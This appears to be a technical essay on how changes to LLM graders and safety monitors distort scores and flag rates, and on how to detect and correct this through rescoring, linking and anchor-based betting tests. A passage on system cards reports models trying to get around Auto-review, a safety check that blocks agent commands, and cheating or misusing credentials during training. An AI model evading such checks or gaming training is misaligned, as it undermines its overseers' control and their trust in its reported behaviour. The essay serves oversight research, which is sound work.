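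Even there, the pattern did not hold at every step. Of eleven steps between consecutive generations, six lowered the accept share by 25 to 71 points and five changed it by no more than 12. OpenAI's models were strict in every generation, and the Opus line became slightly more lenient from 4.7 to 4.8. Other studies found shifts in both directions. Two of Zhang and Yang's three open-weight upgrades made the average score more lenient, as did moving from DeepSeek's cheaper V4 Flash to V4 Pro, but GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) also reports shifts in both directions across five changes of essay grader.

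A stricter grader is also not necessarily more accurate. On 24 papers that Guo examined more closely, human reviewers gave accept-side ratings 31% of the time, compared with 82% for Opus 4.6 and 12% for Opus 5.5. The older version was much too generous and the newer one too harsh. Telling both models that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not help, as Opus 5.5 stayed at 12% and Opus 4.6 rose to 92%. Writing an expected flag rate into a monitor's prompt might not help either.

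Opus 5.5 was stricter than Opus 4.6 partly because it found more faults. Guo removed the scores from both versions' reviews and had GPT-6.1 Sol rate the remaining text. It put 35% to 38% of Opus 4.6's critiques on the accept side, but only 1% of Opus 5.5's. In a neutral rewrite of the critiques, Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6 listed 12. GPT-6.1 Sol found support in the papers for 83% of Opus 5.5's weaknesses and 87% of Opus 4.6's. Similarly, when a monitor flags more cases after an upgrade, some of them could be real cases that the old grader missed. A company that adjusts the threshold to restore the old flag rate might discard them.

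The evidence that newer graders are better is mixed. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of increasing size and successive MiniMax releases on four sets of human-labelled judgments. Only two of the 18 steps from one model to the next brought a statistically robust gain, both from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model to its 4-billion-parameter one, and none of the nine MiniMax steps did. The latest MiniMax release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the two answers it was comparing was reversed.

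In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade how relevant passages were to search queries. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered exact agreement with human grades from 56% to 36% with one prompt, but raised it from 39% to 45% with a rubric-based prompt. A prompt tuned for the old model may not suit its successor, which could explain some losses in agreement.

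Higher average accuracy can also hide new mistakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1 did, but Yu and colleagues found that it misgraded 5.7% of the cases the older version had graded correctly. Those might be the cases that matter most for monitoring, such as a particular way of deleting tests.

Switching providers adds further risk. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han (2026) had five graders from three providers compare nine chatbots. Kendall's tau between each grader's ranking and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. In Zhang and Yang's data, too, replacing a grader with one from another family usually changed the order more than upgrading within a family did.

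### From quality scores to rare flags

Most of these studies concern quality scores, where a shift of a third of a standard deviation seems modest. The same shift matters much more when a threshold is used to flag a rare behavior. Suppose the scores of clean and bad outputs each follow a bell curve with the same spread, 1% of outputs are bad, and the threshold gives the old grader a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99. The next table shows what happens if the new version shifts every score and the threshold stays the same.

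| New grader | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 90% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 0.3 SD more lenient | 84% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 SD stricter | 94% | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| 0.73 SD stricter | 98% | 5.5% | 6.4% |

After the 0.3 SD shift toward strictness, a company that still used the old error rates would calculate a true rate of 2.3% and conclude that the behavior had more than doubled. A shift of 0.73 SD, like the one between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, would more than triple the flag rate. Real scores may not follow bell curves, especially in the tails, so the exact figures would differ.

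The 200-call check also needs changes to work for a rare-behavior monitor. On live traffic, a working monitor of this kind passes about 98% of outputs, so it would always fail the test for too many identical verdicts. A broken grader that flagged nothing would disagree with the old one on only 1.9% of outputs, well under the 10% limit. An anchor set with plenty of bad examples solves both problems. The check can then detect a grader that has stopped working, but 12 clean anchors are far too few to rule out the slight loss of specificity that can double a flag rate. To rule that out, a company would have to run both versions on the same set of thousands of outputs and have people label those where the versions disagree.

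None of these studies measured how an upgrade changes a grader's sensitivity and specificity for rare misbehavior in long agent transcripts. The code-review test is the closest, and it gives little reason to extrapolate from the results on proposals, since Qwen's shift toward leniency nearly disappeared on code (0.08 SD) while Mistral's grew to 0.79 SD. Many monitors also return only yes or no, so they can't show scores bunching together. These monitors may be less prone to Mistral's kind of failure, though this is also untested. Mistral 3.2 still listed defects well, and asking about one specific behavior is more like asking for a list of defects than asking for an overall score.

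## Keeping scores comparable across grader versions

Suppose a company replaces its grader in July, and the flag rate goes from 1.9% in June to 3.1% in August. To compare the two months, the company can score August's outputs with the old grader, score June's outputs with the new one, or run both graders for a while and work out how to convert one's scores into the other's. The options depend on whether the company still has the old grader, the old outputs, or only the old scores.

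### Pinning a version

Pinning a grader means requesting the same exact version every time. The scores then need no conversion, so pinning is the obvious choice for a comparison that lasts a few weeks, such as comparing scores from before and after a model release.

This works with a hosted grader only until the provider withdraws the version. The essay-grading study in *LLM Judges as Raters* lost one of its 12 graders, Claude Sonnet 4, after it had scored all the Portuguese essays. The provider reclassified the model as legacy and closed it to accounts like Sunkavalli's. The service rejected all 12 test essays at the next routine check, so the study has no English scores from that model.

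A company that runs an open-weight grader on its own servers avoids this problem, but it keeps the old version's weaknesses. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) accept that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw had reason to retrain its toxicity classifier, because slurs and coded language change. A monitor for coding agents probably becomes outdated in a similar way, as agents find new ways to cut corners. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw retrained the classifier without letting users stay on an earlier version or publishing a log of changes. They cite lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source testing framework, as a better model for record-keeping. Its contributors raise a test's version number whenever a change breaks comparability, and they record the date and a description of the change.

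### Rescoring the archive

If the company has kept its old outputs, it can rescore them all with the new grader. Every score then comes from the same version. This works even when the new version ranks outputs in a different order, which no conversion formula can handle. The new grader can still misgrade outputs from either period, and if it raises more false alarms on June's outputs than on August's, the comparison is still biased.

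Rescoring short texts is cheap. In Sunkavalli's study, 110,571 calls cost about $460, or 0.4 cents each. Agent transcripts can be hundreds of times longer than an essay, but the company can rescore a random sample instead of all of them. If the flag rate for a month is 2%, a sample of 10,000 transcripts estimates it with a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. Privacy rules may be a bigger obstacle than cost if they require the company to delete user conversations after a few weeks.

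### Overlap periods and linking

In an overlap period, both versions score the same outputs. Any difference beyond ordinary randomness must come from the graders, and the company can use it to convert scores. Testing specialists call this linking. The simplest method subtracts the average gap:

converted score = new score − (new mean − old mean)

Linear linking also adjusts for a difference in spread (SD):

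converted score = old mean + (old SD / new SD) × (new score − new mean)

Suppose that on the overlap outputs, the old grader's risk scores have a mean of 30 and an SD of 10, and the new grader's have a mean of 38 and an SD of 15. A new score of 68 converts to 60 with the mean offset and to 50 with linear linking. If the old threshold was 55, that output would be flagged only with the mean offset.

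Equipercentile linking converts each new score to the old score with the same percentile rank. If 68 is higher than 97% of the new scores, it becomes the old score that was higher than 97% of the old ones. The conversion doesn't have to be a straight line, and it can account for an upgrade that makes the grader stricter on weak outputs and more lenient on strong ones. But it needs a lot of data at the extremes, which is where the threshold for a rare behavior lies. With 1,000 overlap outputs, the top 1% of the curve depends on ten of them.

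An engineer might instead fit a regression that predicts the old score from the new one. This gives the best guess for each output, but the guesses cluster closer to the average than the old scores did. If the two versions' scores correlate at 0.6, the predictions have 60% of the old scores' standard deviation. Assuming normally distributed scores, a threshold two standard deviations above the old mean would flag 2.3% of the old scores but only 0.04% of the predicted ones.

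Many monitors return only yes or no, which leaves no scores to shift or stretch. The company can still convert an old flag rate by using two shares from the overlap:

expected new flag rate = old flag rate × a + (1 − old flag rate) × b

Here a is the share of the old grader's flags that the new grader also flags, and b is the share of the old grader's passes that the new grader flags. Suppose that on 10,000 outputs the old grader flags 190, and the new grader flags 170 of those plus 150 others. The flag rate then goes from 1.9% to 3.2%. For an earlier month with an old flag rate of 2.8%, the formula gives an estimated rate of 4.0% under the new grader.

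The 4.0% figure is right only if a and b were the same in the earlier month. If most of the extra flags that month were false alarms of a kind the new grader no longer raises, the figure is too high. Rescoring a sample of that month's outputs would show whether it is right, so linking is mainly useful when the old outputs are gone.

Scoring the same outputs with both versions makes the comparison more precise. In this example, the standard error of the gap between versions is 0.13 points, compared with 0.22 if each version had scored a separate sample of 10,000. But linking errors add up over repeated upgrades. A company that had upgraded to every Claude Opus release between February and September 2026 would have needed four links. If the errors in those links are independent, their combined error would typically be twice that of a single link.

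A company could also choose the new threshold so that both versions flag the same share of the outputs they both scored. This is equipercentile linking at a single point. It prevents a jump in the charted flag rate when the grader changes, but it may discard real cases that only the new version finds.

### Trend scoring in educational testing

Examiners had this problem long before language models. When a test reuses an essay question after four years, a higher average can mean that students are writing better or that the current raters are more generous. Testing programs separate the two by having current raters rescore a sample of the earlier papers, a practice called trend scoring. The U.S. National Assessment of Educational Progress and TIMSS, an international survey of mathematics and science, both do this.

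Suppose the average exam score on a six-point scale rises from 3.1 to 3.4. If current raters give the old papers an average of 3.3, then 0.2 of the 0.3-point rise comes from the raters and 0.1 from the students. In 2010, Sooyeon Kim, Michael Walker and Frederick McHale compared several methods of putting written exams from different years on one scale. Reusing the earlier raters' scores without rescoring produced much more bias than the other methods.

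The problem is much larger with language models. On Sunkavalli's English essays, the average scores of two trained human raters differed by at most about 1% of the scale, while those of 11 language models spanned 15% to 33% of it, depending on the essay set. Part of this contrast arises because a range across 11 graders tends to be wider than a gap between two, but the standard deviation of the models' averages was still 8 to 15 times that of the humans'.

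### Five upgrades on the same essays

Sunkavalli's 12 graders were models from four providers, and they scored 2,377 essays three times each. The set included 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 English essays from a 2012 scoring competition. On the Portuguese essays, all 12 models correlated with the human scores about equally well, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points, with Llama 3.3 averaging 30 points above the human average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaging 189 below it.

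The study includes five pairs of older and newer versions. In the table, a positive number means the newer version is more lenient. The English figures follow from the severity Sunkavalli reports for each grader, averaged over four sets of essays.

| Upgrade | Portuguese, points out of 1,000 | Portuguese, % of scale | English, % of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | +4.5 | not tested |
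| Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | −13.3 | +3.3 |
| Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +12.5 | +10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 → 4 Maverick | −71 | −7.1 | −2.0 |

All five Portuguese shifts were larger than chance would plausibly produce, even allowing for the number of comparisons. The shifts went in both directions, sometimes within one model family. Sonnet, for example, became more lenient and then much harsher.

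The move to Sonnet 4.6 made the grader harsher by 13% of the scale in Portuguese and more lenient by about 3% in English. Applying the offset measured on one set of essays to the other would have made the comparison worse. The difference may come from the rubrics rather than the language, because the Portuguese rubric asked for five separate scores and the English one asked for a single overall score. When Sunkavalli changed only this feature on the same Portuguese essays, the graders' severity shifted by between −0.79 and +0.41 SD. Whatever the cause, a company should link grader versions using its own traffic and rubric.

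A school tracking its students' average score would have seen a false decline of 133 points when the grader changed from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, or about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays reduced the false decline to 0.1 points on average. In a single deployment, the remaining error was typically 6.6 points and was within 13 points 95% of the time.

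If a school uses mean offsets and calibrates both grader versions on the same essays, it can compare the versions without human scores. Each offset is the version's mean score minus the human mean, so subtracting one offset from the other cancels the human mean and leaves the gap between the versions. One hundred essays without human scores would therefore remove the false decline just as well. Human scores are needed to show whether either version's scores are too high or too low.

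Calibration reduced the error on individual essays much less. With 100 labelled essays, a mean offset lowered the typical error from 191 points to 160. Linear linking lowered it to 154, but the difference between the two methods is too small to be reliable. Equipercentile linking did worse, at 178, because it overfitted the sample. These figures already use the average of three runs per essay, so more runs would barely help. Some of the error also comes from the human scores, which were collected from practice-essay websites and may not be very consistent.

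With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed under the human scores but failed under the uncalibrated Nova Lite, and another 1% did the reverse. After calibration, the figures were 10% and 16%, so about a quarter of the verdicts were still wrong. For a monitor, linking can therefore make monthly flag rates comparable while many individual flags remain wrong.

A single offset also fails when a grader's severity depends on how good the essay is. On the Portuguese essays, the models averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 below them for the strongest fifth. Much of that pattern could appear even without any bias, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that the human rater overrated, and an independent grader would score those lower on average. To check, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human rater's scores and compared the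 models' scores with the other rater's. In two of the four sets of essays, all 11 models were still relatively harsher on better essays. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse.

That test compares models with people, so it doesn't show whether the gap between two versions depends on quality. Zhang and Yang's results are more direct evidence that it can, because Gemma became stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. A company can check for this by computing the offset separately for low, middle and high scores in the overlap.

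When both versions scored a fixed set of 20 essays, a paired t-test detected four of the five upgrade shifts at least 86% of the time, with false alarms about 5% of the time. Detecting the 19-point Opus shift took about 100 essays. Score differences between versions had an SD of at least 47 points, so the standard error on 20 essays is more than 10 points, too large to detect a 19-point shift reliably. Sunkavalli added the calibration and monitoring tests after registering the main study, so they are more exploratory than the evidence for the shifts.

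### Perspective API

Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, scores text from 0 to 1, and researchers often count anything above 0.5 as toxic. It handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Wu and Resnick noticed its scores drop in 2022. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how such changes had affected published results.

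Pozzobon's team began with RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 dataset that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. Its creators had chosen 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the Perspective scale. When the team rescored the sentences in February 2023, 5,228 scored in the top quarter and 48,600 in the bottom quarter. Each sentence is split into a prompt and a continuation. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper's text gives 49%. Only 232 prompts had moved from non-toxic to toxic.

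The changes also affected model rankings. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored each model when the model was added and kept that score. Rescoring in April 2023, when HELM had been running for only about six months, changed the share of outputs rated toxic for 13 of the 37 models. This moved 24 models to a different rank, including at least 11 whose own scores had not changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

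Studies that copied scores from older papers had the same problem. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had a published worst-case toxicity of 33.2%, but rescoring its outputs a few months later gave 23.6%. A researcher who scored a new method with the latest version of the classifier and compared it with UDDIA's published figure would have credited the new method with a change in the classifier. Pozzobon's team advises researchers to rescore rivals' outputs every time and to treat comparisons as unreliable when those outputs were never released.

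Rescoring only part of the data can also mislead. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the models' continuations but kept the 2020 labels on the prompts, the models looked less toxic than when they rescored both. The old "toxic" group still contained thousands of prompts that the newer version scored as mild. A company that groups traffic by its grader's scores would also have to redo the grouping when it rescores.

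For benchmarks that keep adding models, they recommend rescoring a control set each time a model is added. If the control scores have changed, they recommend rescoring every earlier model and marking or removing any that can't be rescored.

Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on 31 December 2026. After that, nobody will be able to use it to check an old score or score a new text. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so a successor can score the same texts and be linked to Perspective's final version. The release contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, and some texts from social media may no longer be available. It also doesn't cover earlier versions, so a successor can be linked to the 2020 classifier only through collections like RealToxicityPrompts, where researchers published the texts with the scores they received at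 the time.

### How system cards compare models

AI companies face the same choice whenever they publish a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly run their current tests and graders on older models instead of converting old scores. This method is better as long as the older models can still be run, because it doesn't require assuming how two graders' scores relate.

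OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that policies, graders and datasets change, so scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with those in the new card, and readers should use the new card's comparison figures instead. Those figures come from the latest versions of the older models, which OpenAI may have updated since launch, so an older model's score can differ between two cards because the model itself changed.

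OpenAI published the card on 3 September and added results for two smaller models on 22 September, using slightly updated versions of several alignment tests. One test measures how often a model tries to get around Auto-review, a safety check that can block an agent's commands. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs in the original card and 7.3% in the update. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between runs. OpenAI reran Sol for the update, so it includes the right comparison, in which Sol's rate was 70% higher than GPT-5.6 Luna's 4.3%. Comparing Luna's figure with Sol's original 5% would have made the two models seem nearly equal. GPT-6 Astra made no attempts in either version.

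Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains a clear example of a rerun. To compare how often models mention being graded, Anthropic took new samples from Opus 5 on the tasks it had used for Mythos 5.1 and had one judge grade both. The card also includes something close to archive rescoring, a comparison of how often each model since Opus 4.6 cheated successfully during training, with Opus 4.8 as the judge throughout. Opus 4.6 is older than that judge, so Anthropic must have scored Opus 4.6's training episodes later.

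Anthropic points out that using one judge doesn't remove differences in the tasks. Its classifier for misused credentials never flagged Mythos 5.1 on a fixed set of training tasks, but it flagged 0.43% of episodes across the model's full training mix, which included newer tasks.

For its broad behavioral audit, Anthropic runs about 4,100 simulated sessions per model and says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Mythos 5 judged the sessions for this card. The charts give the same number of sessions for every model, which suggests that Anthropic reran the audit on the older models. Mythos 5 was also one of the models compared, so any tendency to favor its own behavior would affect the ranking even with a fixed judge.

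Companies can also misstate which grader produced a score. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had described a grading change on the BenchCAD benchmark that the published runs did not yet include. Saving the grader's version with each score would make such errors easier to catch.

Some live monitors can't use any of these methods. OpenAI trains its activation classifiers, which read a model's internal state, separately for each model because the patterns differ between models. The old classifier probably won't work on the new model, and the new classifier can't rescore the old model's records, so the two can't overlap. To compare flag rates across a model release, OpenAI would need a grader that reads both models' transcripts as text.

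## Detecting grader changes with a fixed set of labelled examples

A company can link two grader versions only if it knows the grader has changed. When a provider updates a hosted model without notice, the company sees only a change in the flag rate. Rescoring an anchor set can show whether the grader has changed. Li turned this into a statistical test, with a rule for attributing an alarm to either the grader or the monitored model.

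### The anchor argument

The anchor outputs and the labels people gave them before monitoring began never change. The company picks anchors to rescore at random, using the same method each time. If the average gap between the grader's scores and the labels shifts and stays shifted, the grader must have changed, because nothing else in the comparison could have. Changes in the monitored model can't cause the shift, because the anchors include none of its new outputs.

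The shift has to last because many graders score slightly differently on a second run. The company also has to freeze everything the grader reads, which can be more than the output. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026), from Meta, describes business agents that answer from a merchant's catalogue and price list, and graders that check the answers against the same facts. If a grader looked up today's prices while rescoring an anchor from March, it could mark a correct answer wrong even though the grader itself hadn't changed. Saving each anchor with the facts needed to grade it prevents this.

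Even when the premises hold, the conclusion applies only to the anchors. The grader's shift on live traffic can be larger or smaller, as Zhang and Yang found when they compared anchors with a larger pool of proposals.

### What stable anchors leave open

Stable grades on the anchors show only that the grader still treats those outputs as it used to. Its error rates on live traffic can still change, because even an unchanged grader can make different mistakes on new topics, lengths or styles.

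Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such an error shift in *PromptOps*. Their graders scored chatbot conversations from online shops from 1 to 5, and the mix of conversations changed abruptly after item 214 of each stream. The team revised the grading prompt at scheduled points but used the same prompt for the 51 items before the change and the 51 after it. In streams that began with low-scoring conversations, the median error of GPT-5.4-nano with one tuned rubric rose from 0.37 to 0.66 points. Gemma 4's error with another rubric rose from 0.34 to 1.04, and an anchor set would not have detected either increase.

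The tuned rubrics may have fitted the earlier conversations too closely. But GPT-5.4-nano's error with the original, untuned prompt also changed at the same point. It fell from about 0.85 to about 0.62, judging by the improvements that Kleinkop and colleagues report over that prompt. These are medians over only three streams, so the exact values are uncertain, but the change in traffic alone made one fixed grader worse and another better.

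Graders can also do well on curated tests and poorly on live traffic. Luo and Gao's graders had been in production for over a year, and every component's metrics looked acceptable. The first audit against live conversations put their Youden's J at −0.022 for failures caused by the agent, which is no better than guessing. The graders may never have detected these failures well, so the case isn't evidence of drift. It does support Luo and Gao's view that a finite test set can't guarantee performance on changing traffic. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a grader that was validated on short code-review summaries and may not work on long incident reports.

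New material doesn't always make a grader less reliable. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* describes a large online test of a recommendation system in which people relabelled a fresh sample every week. The grader stayed within the range of the human raters each time, even on newly added titles.

Li's procedure attributes a fall in live scores to the monitored model, with the verdict "system", when the anchor scores don't change. That verdict is wrong if live scores fell because of an error shift or only because users started sending harder requests. Li's proofs don't bound either mistake, because they assume that a fall in an unchanged grader's scores is a real fall in quality. "System" is therefore best read as "the grader has probably not changed".

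### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose a company tests the anchors for a shift at the 5% significance level. If it runs the test once, at a sample size fixed in advance, an unchanged grader causes a false alarm 5% of the time. But a monitor repeats the test whenever new scores arrive, and each repetition adds to the chance of a false alarm.

*Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) describes the same problem in A/B tests of websites. Someone who keeps testing until a result is significant is certain to get one eventually, even if there is no effect. With 10,000 observations, the false-alarm rate is more than twice its nominal level. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports 1,000 simulated surveys with no real effect, each tested after every ten respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th. An ordinary test gave a false alarm at some point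 in about 35% of them, compared with under 5% for a test designed for continuous monitoring.

A rolling window can make the problem worse because it discards old data, which makes each new window almost a fresh test. Li applied a rolling z-test, which compares the recent average gap with its baseline, to streams in which the grader never changed. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of the TL;DR streams (both datasets are described below). Running 27 independent tests at the 5% level would also give a 75% chance of at least one false alarm. In streams where the grader did change, 16 of 60 alarms on HelpSteer2 and 10 of 60 on TL;DR came before the change.

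### Testing by betting

Li's alternative measures the evidence for a change in the grader as the wealth of an imaginary gambler, who starts with one dollar and bets that the grader has changed. If it hasn't, every bet is fair and the gambler is unlikely to get rich. If it has, and the bets are in the right direction, the money grows exponentially.

At regular intervals, the current grader rescores one anchor drawn at random. Scores and human labels both run from 0 to 1, and the gap statistic puts their difference on the same range:

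gap statistic = (grader's score − human label + 1) / 2

A value of 0.5 means that the grader and the human agree. The baseline is the average gap statistic over all the anchors at the start. A gambler who bets that the grader has become harsher multiplies the wealth after each rescoring by:

multiplier = 1 + bet × (baseline − gap statistic)

A second gambler reverses the sign of the difference to bet that the grader has become more lenient. The size of each bet depends only on earlier rescorings and is capped so that wealth can't go below zero.

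The next table follows the first gambler through five rescorings, with a baseline of 0.5 and, for simplicity, a constant bet of 0.8.

| Human label | Grader's score | Gap statistic | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.90 | 1.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 1.20 | 1.43 |

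Wealth of 1.43 is very weak evidence. If every score fell by 0.25, the gap statistic would fall by 0.125 on average, and wealth would grow by about 10% per rescoring, reaching 100 after about 49 rescorings. With a bet of 2, the largest allowed at this baseline, wealth would reach 100 after about 21 rescorings.

When the grader hasn't changed, the average gap statistic equals the baseline, so the average multiplier is exactly 1 whatever the bet. Ville's inequality (1939) then implies that the chance of the gambler's wealth ever growing from $1 to $100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the game lasts. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching $100. If more than 1% of games ended that way, the average final wealth would exceed the initial $1, which is impossible because no strategy makes a fair game profitable on average. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) likewise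 states that the chance of ever doubling one's money in a series of fair bets is no more than 50%.

The 1% limit on false alarms applies to the whole game, so a company can check a gambler's wealth after every rescoring without raising the false-alarm rate. Li runs one pair of gamblers for each rubric. HelpSteer2 has five rubrics, so there are ten gamblers, and an alarm sounds when any gambler's wealth reaches 100. Each gambler has at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, so the chance that any of the ten does is at most 10%.

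Over a limited period, this threshold is stricter than necessary. Li's anchor alarm went off in only 2 of 60 unchanged streams on each dataset, or about 3%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to use a lower threshold, which detects changes sooner, if the tester commits in advance to a last day of monitoring. A company that monitors its grader indefinitely can't make that commitment, so it can't use the lower threshold.

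### Two alarms and a guard window

The anchor alarm monitors the main grader, and a separate main alarm monitors live traffic. A cheap grader scores every live output, and the main grader, the one that might change, scores a sample of them (30% in Li's featured setup). Prediction-powered inference combines the two sets of scores into an average for each topic and rubric. The main alarm uses the same kind of betting as the anchor alarm and sounds when there is enough evidence that one of these averages has fallen more than 0.05 below its healthy level.

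If the grader becomes harsher, the live scores fall too, which can set off the main alarm even though the monitored model hasn't changed. After a main alarm, Li therefore waits for a set number of further outputs, called the guard window, before concluding that the model has changed.

| Main alarm | Anchor alarm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Never sounds | Never sounds | None |
| Never sounds | Sounds | Judge |
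| Sounds | Sounds first, or before the guard window ends | Judge |
| Sounds | Has not sounded when the guard window ends | System |

If only the monitored model has changed, the chance of a "judge" verdict is at most 10%, because that verdict requires a false anchor alarm. The chance of the opposite mistake, blaming the model when the grader has changed, has no such limit. When the grader has changed, the verdict is correct only if the anchor alarm sounds before the guard window closes, which depends on how quickly evidence accumulates for each alarm.

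### Li's experiments

Li tested the procedure on two datasets with human ratings. HelpSteer2 contains assistant responses rated on five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. TL;DR contains summaries rated on four, such as accuracy and coverage. Li took 1,498 items from each dataset and simulated streams of 1,200 outputs, using 60 random streams per condition. Li introduced any change after the 300th output.

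In the first test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader. Average scores rose by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how many of the 60 swaps the anchor alarm detected.

| Anchors | Rescoring frequency | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One per 20 outputs | 4 | 4 |
| 150 | One per 8 outputs | 37 | 23 |
| 200 | One per 5 outputs | 60 | 50 |

With 200 anchors and the featured main alarm, the median detection delay was 498 outputs (100 rescorings) on HelpSteer2 and 555 outputs (111 rescorings) on TL;DR. The count of 60 detections out of 60 probably includes two false alarms that happened to count as detections, because the detection rate was 97% in a separate comparison on the same anchor stream.

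That comparison included Page–Hinkley, an older change detector whose threshold Li set using 60 separate streams with no change. It kept false alarms to 8% on HelpSteer2 and 3% on TL;DR but detected the swap in only 8% and 40% of streams, respectively. The betting test detected the swap more often and needed no calibration streams.

The second test was harder because it made the grader stricter, which can set off the main alarm. Li kept the same Gemini model but told it to reserve the top score for flawless work and choose the lower score when in doubt. Half of the 120 streams from each dataset had only this change, and the other half also had a real regression in the monitored model. With a guard window of 300 outputs, the verdict was "judge" in 110 of the 120 HelpSteer2 streams and in all 120 TL;DR streams. Shortening the window to 50 outputs raised wrong "system" verdicts from 10 to 29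 on HelpSteer2 and from none to five on TL;DR. The prompt lowered scores more on TL;DR, so the anchor alarm sounded sooner there.

With too few anchors, attribution became unreliable. Li simulated a grader that had become harsher by 0.25 and used a 50-output guard window. With 200 anchors and one rescoring per five outputs, the procedure wrongly attributed the change to the model in none of 120 HelpSteer2 streams and six of 120 TL;DR streams. With 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 outputs, it made this error in 98 HelpSteer2 streams and 112 TL;DR streams, because the main alarm sounded long before the anchor test had enough evidence. A company with an anchor test this weak would be better off with no verdict, since a verdict of "system" would give it false confidence that the grader was fine.

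Making the main alarm more sensitive causes the same problem. On HelpSteer2, with the stricter prompt, 200 anchors and the short guard window, wrong "system" verdicts rose from 3% at the least sensitive setting to 33% at the most sensitive. But the main alarm needs that sensitivity to catch real regressions. When only the monitored model got worse, even the most sensitive setting led to the right verdict in just 41 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams, compared with 56 of 60 on TL;DR.

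### When the model and the grader both change

In 57 of the 110 streams with correct verdicts, only the grader had changed, so "judge" was the full answer. In the other 53, the monitored model had also got worse. Li deliberately counts "judge" as correct there too, because a changed grader makes the main alarm untrustworthy. But a company that read the verdict as "the model is fine" would miss a real regression in all 53 of these streams.

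The verdict also doesn't account for the size of the grader's change. A shift of 0.03 on the anchors would produce a verdict of "judge" even if live scores had fallen by 0.30, although a change that small could hardly explain most of the fall.

Li says that the only downside of a wider guard window is a longer wait. That is true in the experiments, where no grader changed after a real regression had set off the main alarm. In a live system, a provider might update the grader during the wait, which would change a correct "system" verdict to "judge". A wider window makes this more likely.

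### Limits of the evidence

The model swap is not much like a silent update because it replaced a Pro model with a Flash model, which is a different and usually cheaper product line. The procedure never attributed the resulting score changes to the monitored model, but as Li acknowledges, that is partly because the swap made scores more lenient and the main alarm triggers only when scores fall. The stricter prompt is therefore a better test of attribution.

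All 60 detections come from the same grader swap. Li collected each grader's scores once and replayed them in different random orders, so the result shows that the alarm reliably detects this particular swap. How often it would detect others is unknown.

Replaying stored scores also removes the grader's randomness. In the simulations, an unchanged grader gives each anchor exactly the score it gave before, so the baseline is exact. In a live system, a baseline from one pass over 200 anchors would be slightly wrong. If repeat scores typically differ from the grader's own average by 0.1, the baseline would be off by about 0.007, and a betting test that runs long enough will detect even an error that small. If the gaps between grader and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, a false alarm becomes likely after roughly 12,000 rescorings, so the 10% limit on false alarms no longer holds.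 Averaging many early runs would delay this. It would be better to test only for shifts above some tolerance, as Li's main alarm already does.

A long period of stable scores also slows detection. Each bet depends on the average of all past gaps, and after years of stable scores that average would stay near zero long after a change. In Li's featured setup, the change came after 60 rescorings, and the stricter prompt on HelpSteer2 then took a median of 74 more to detect. By a rough calculation, it would have taken about 180 if the change had come after 600. *E-detectors* (2022) presents a method for detecting changes at an unknown time, which in effect starts a new gambler at every step. It guarantees a long average time until a false alarm, whereas Li's method limits the chance that one ever happens. The *E-detectors* guarantee is probably more useful for a monitor that will run for years.

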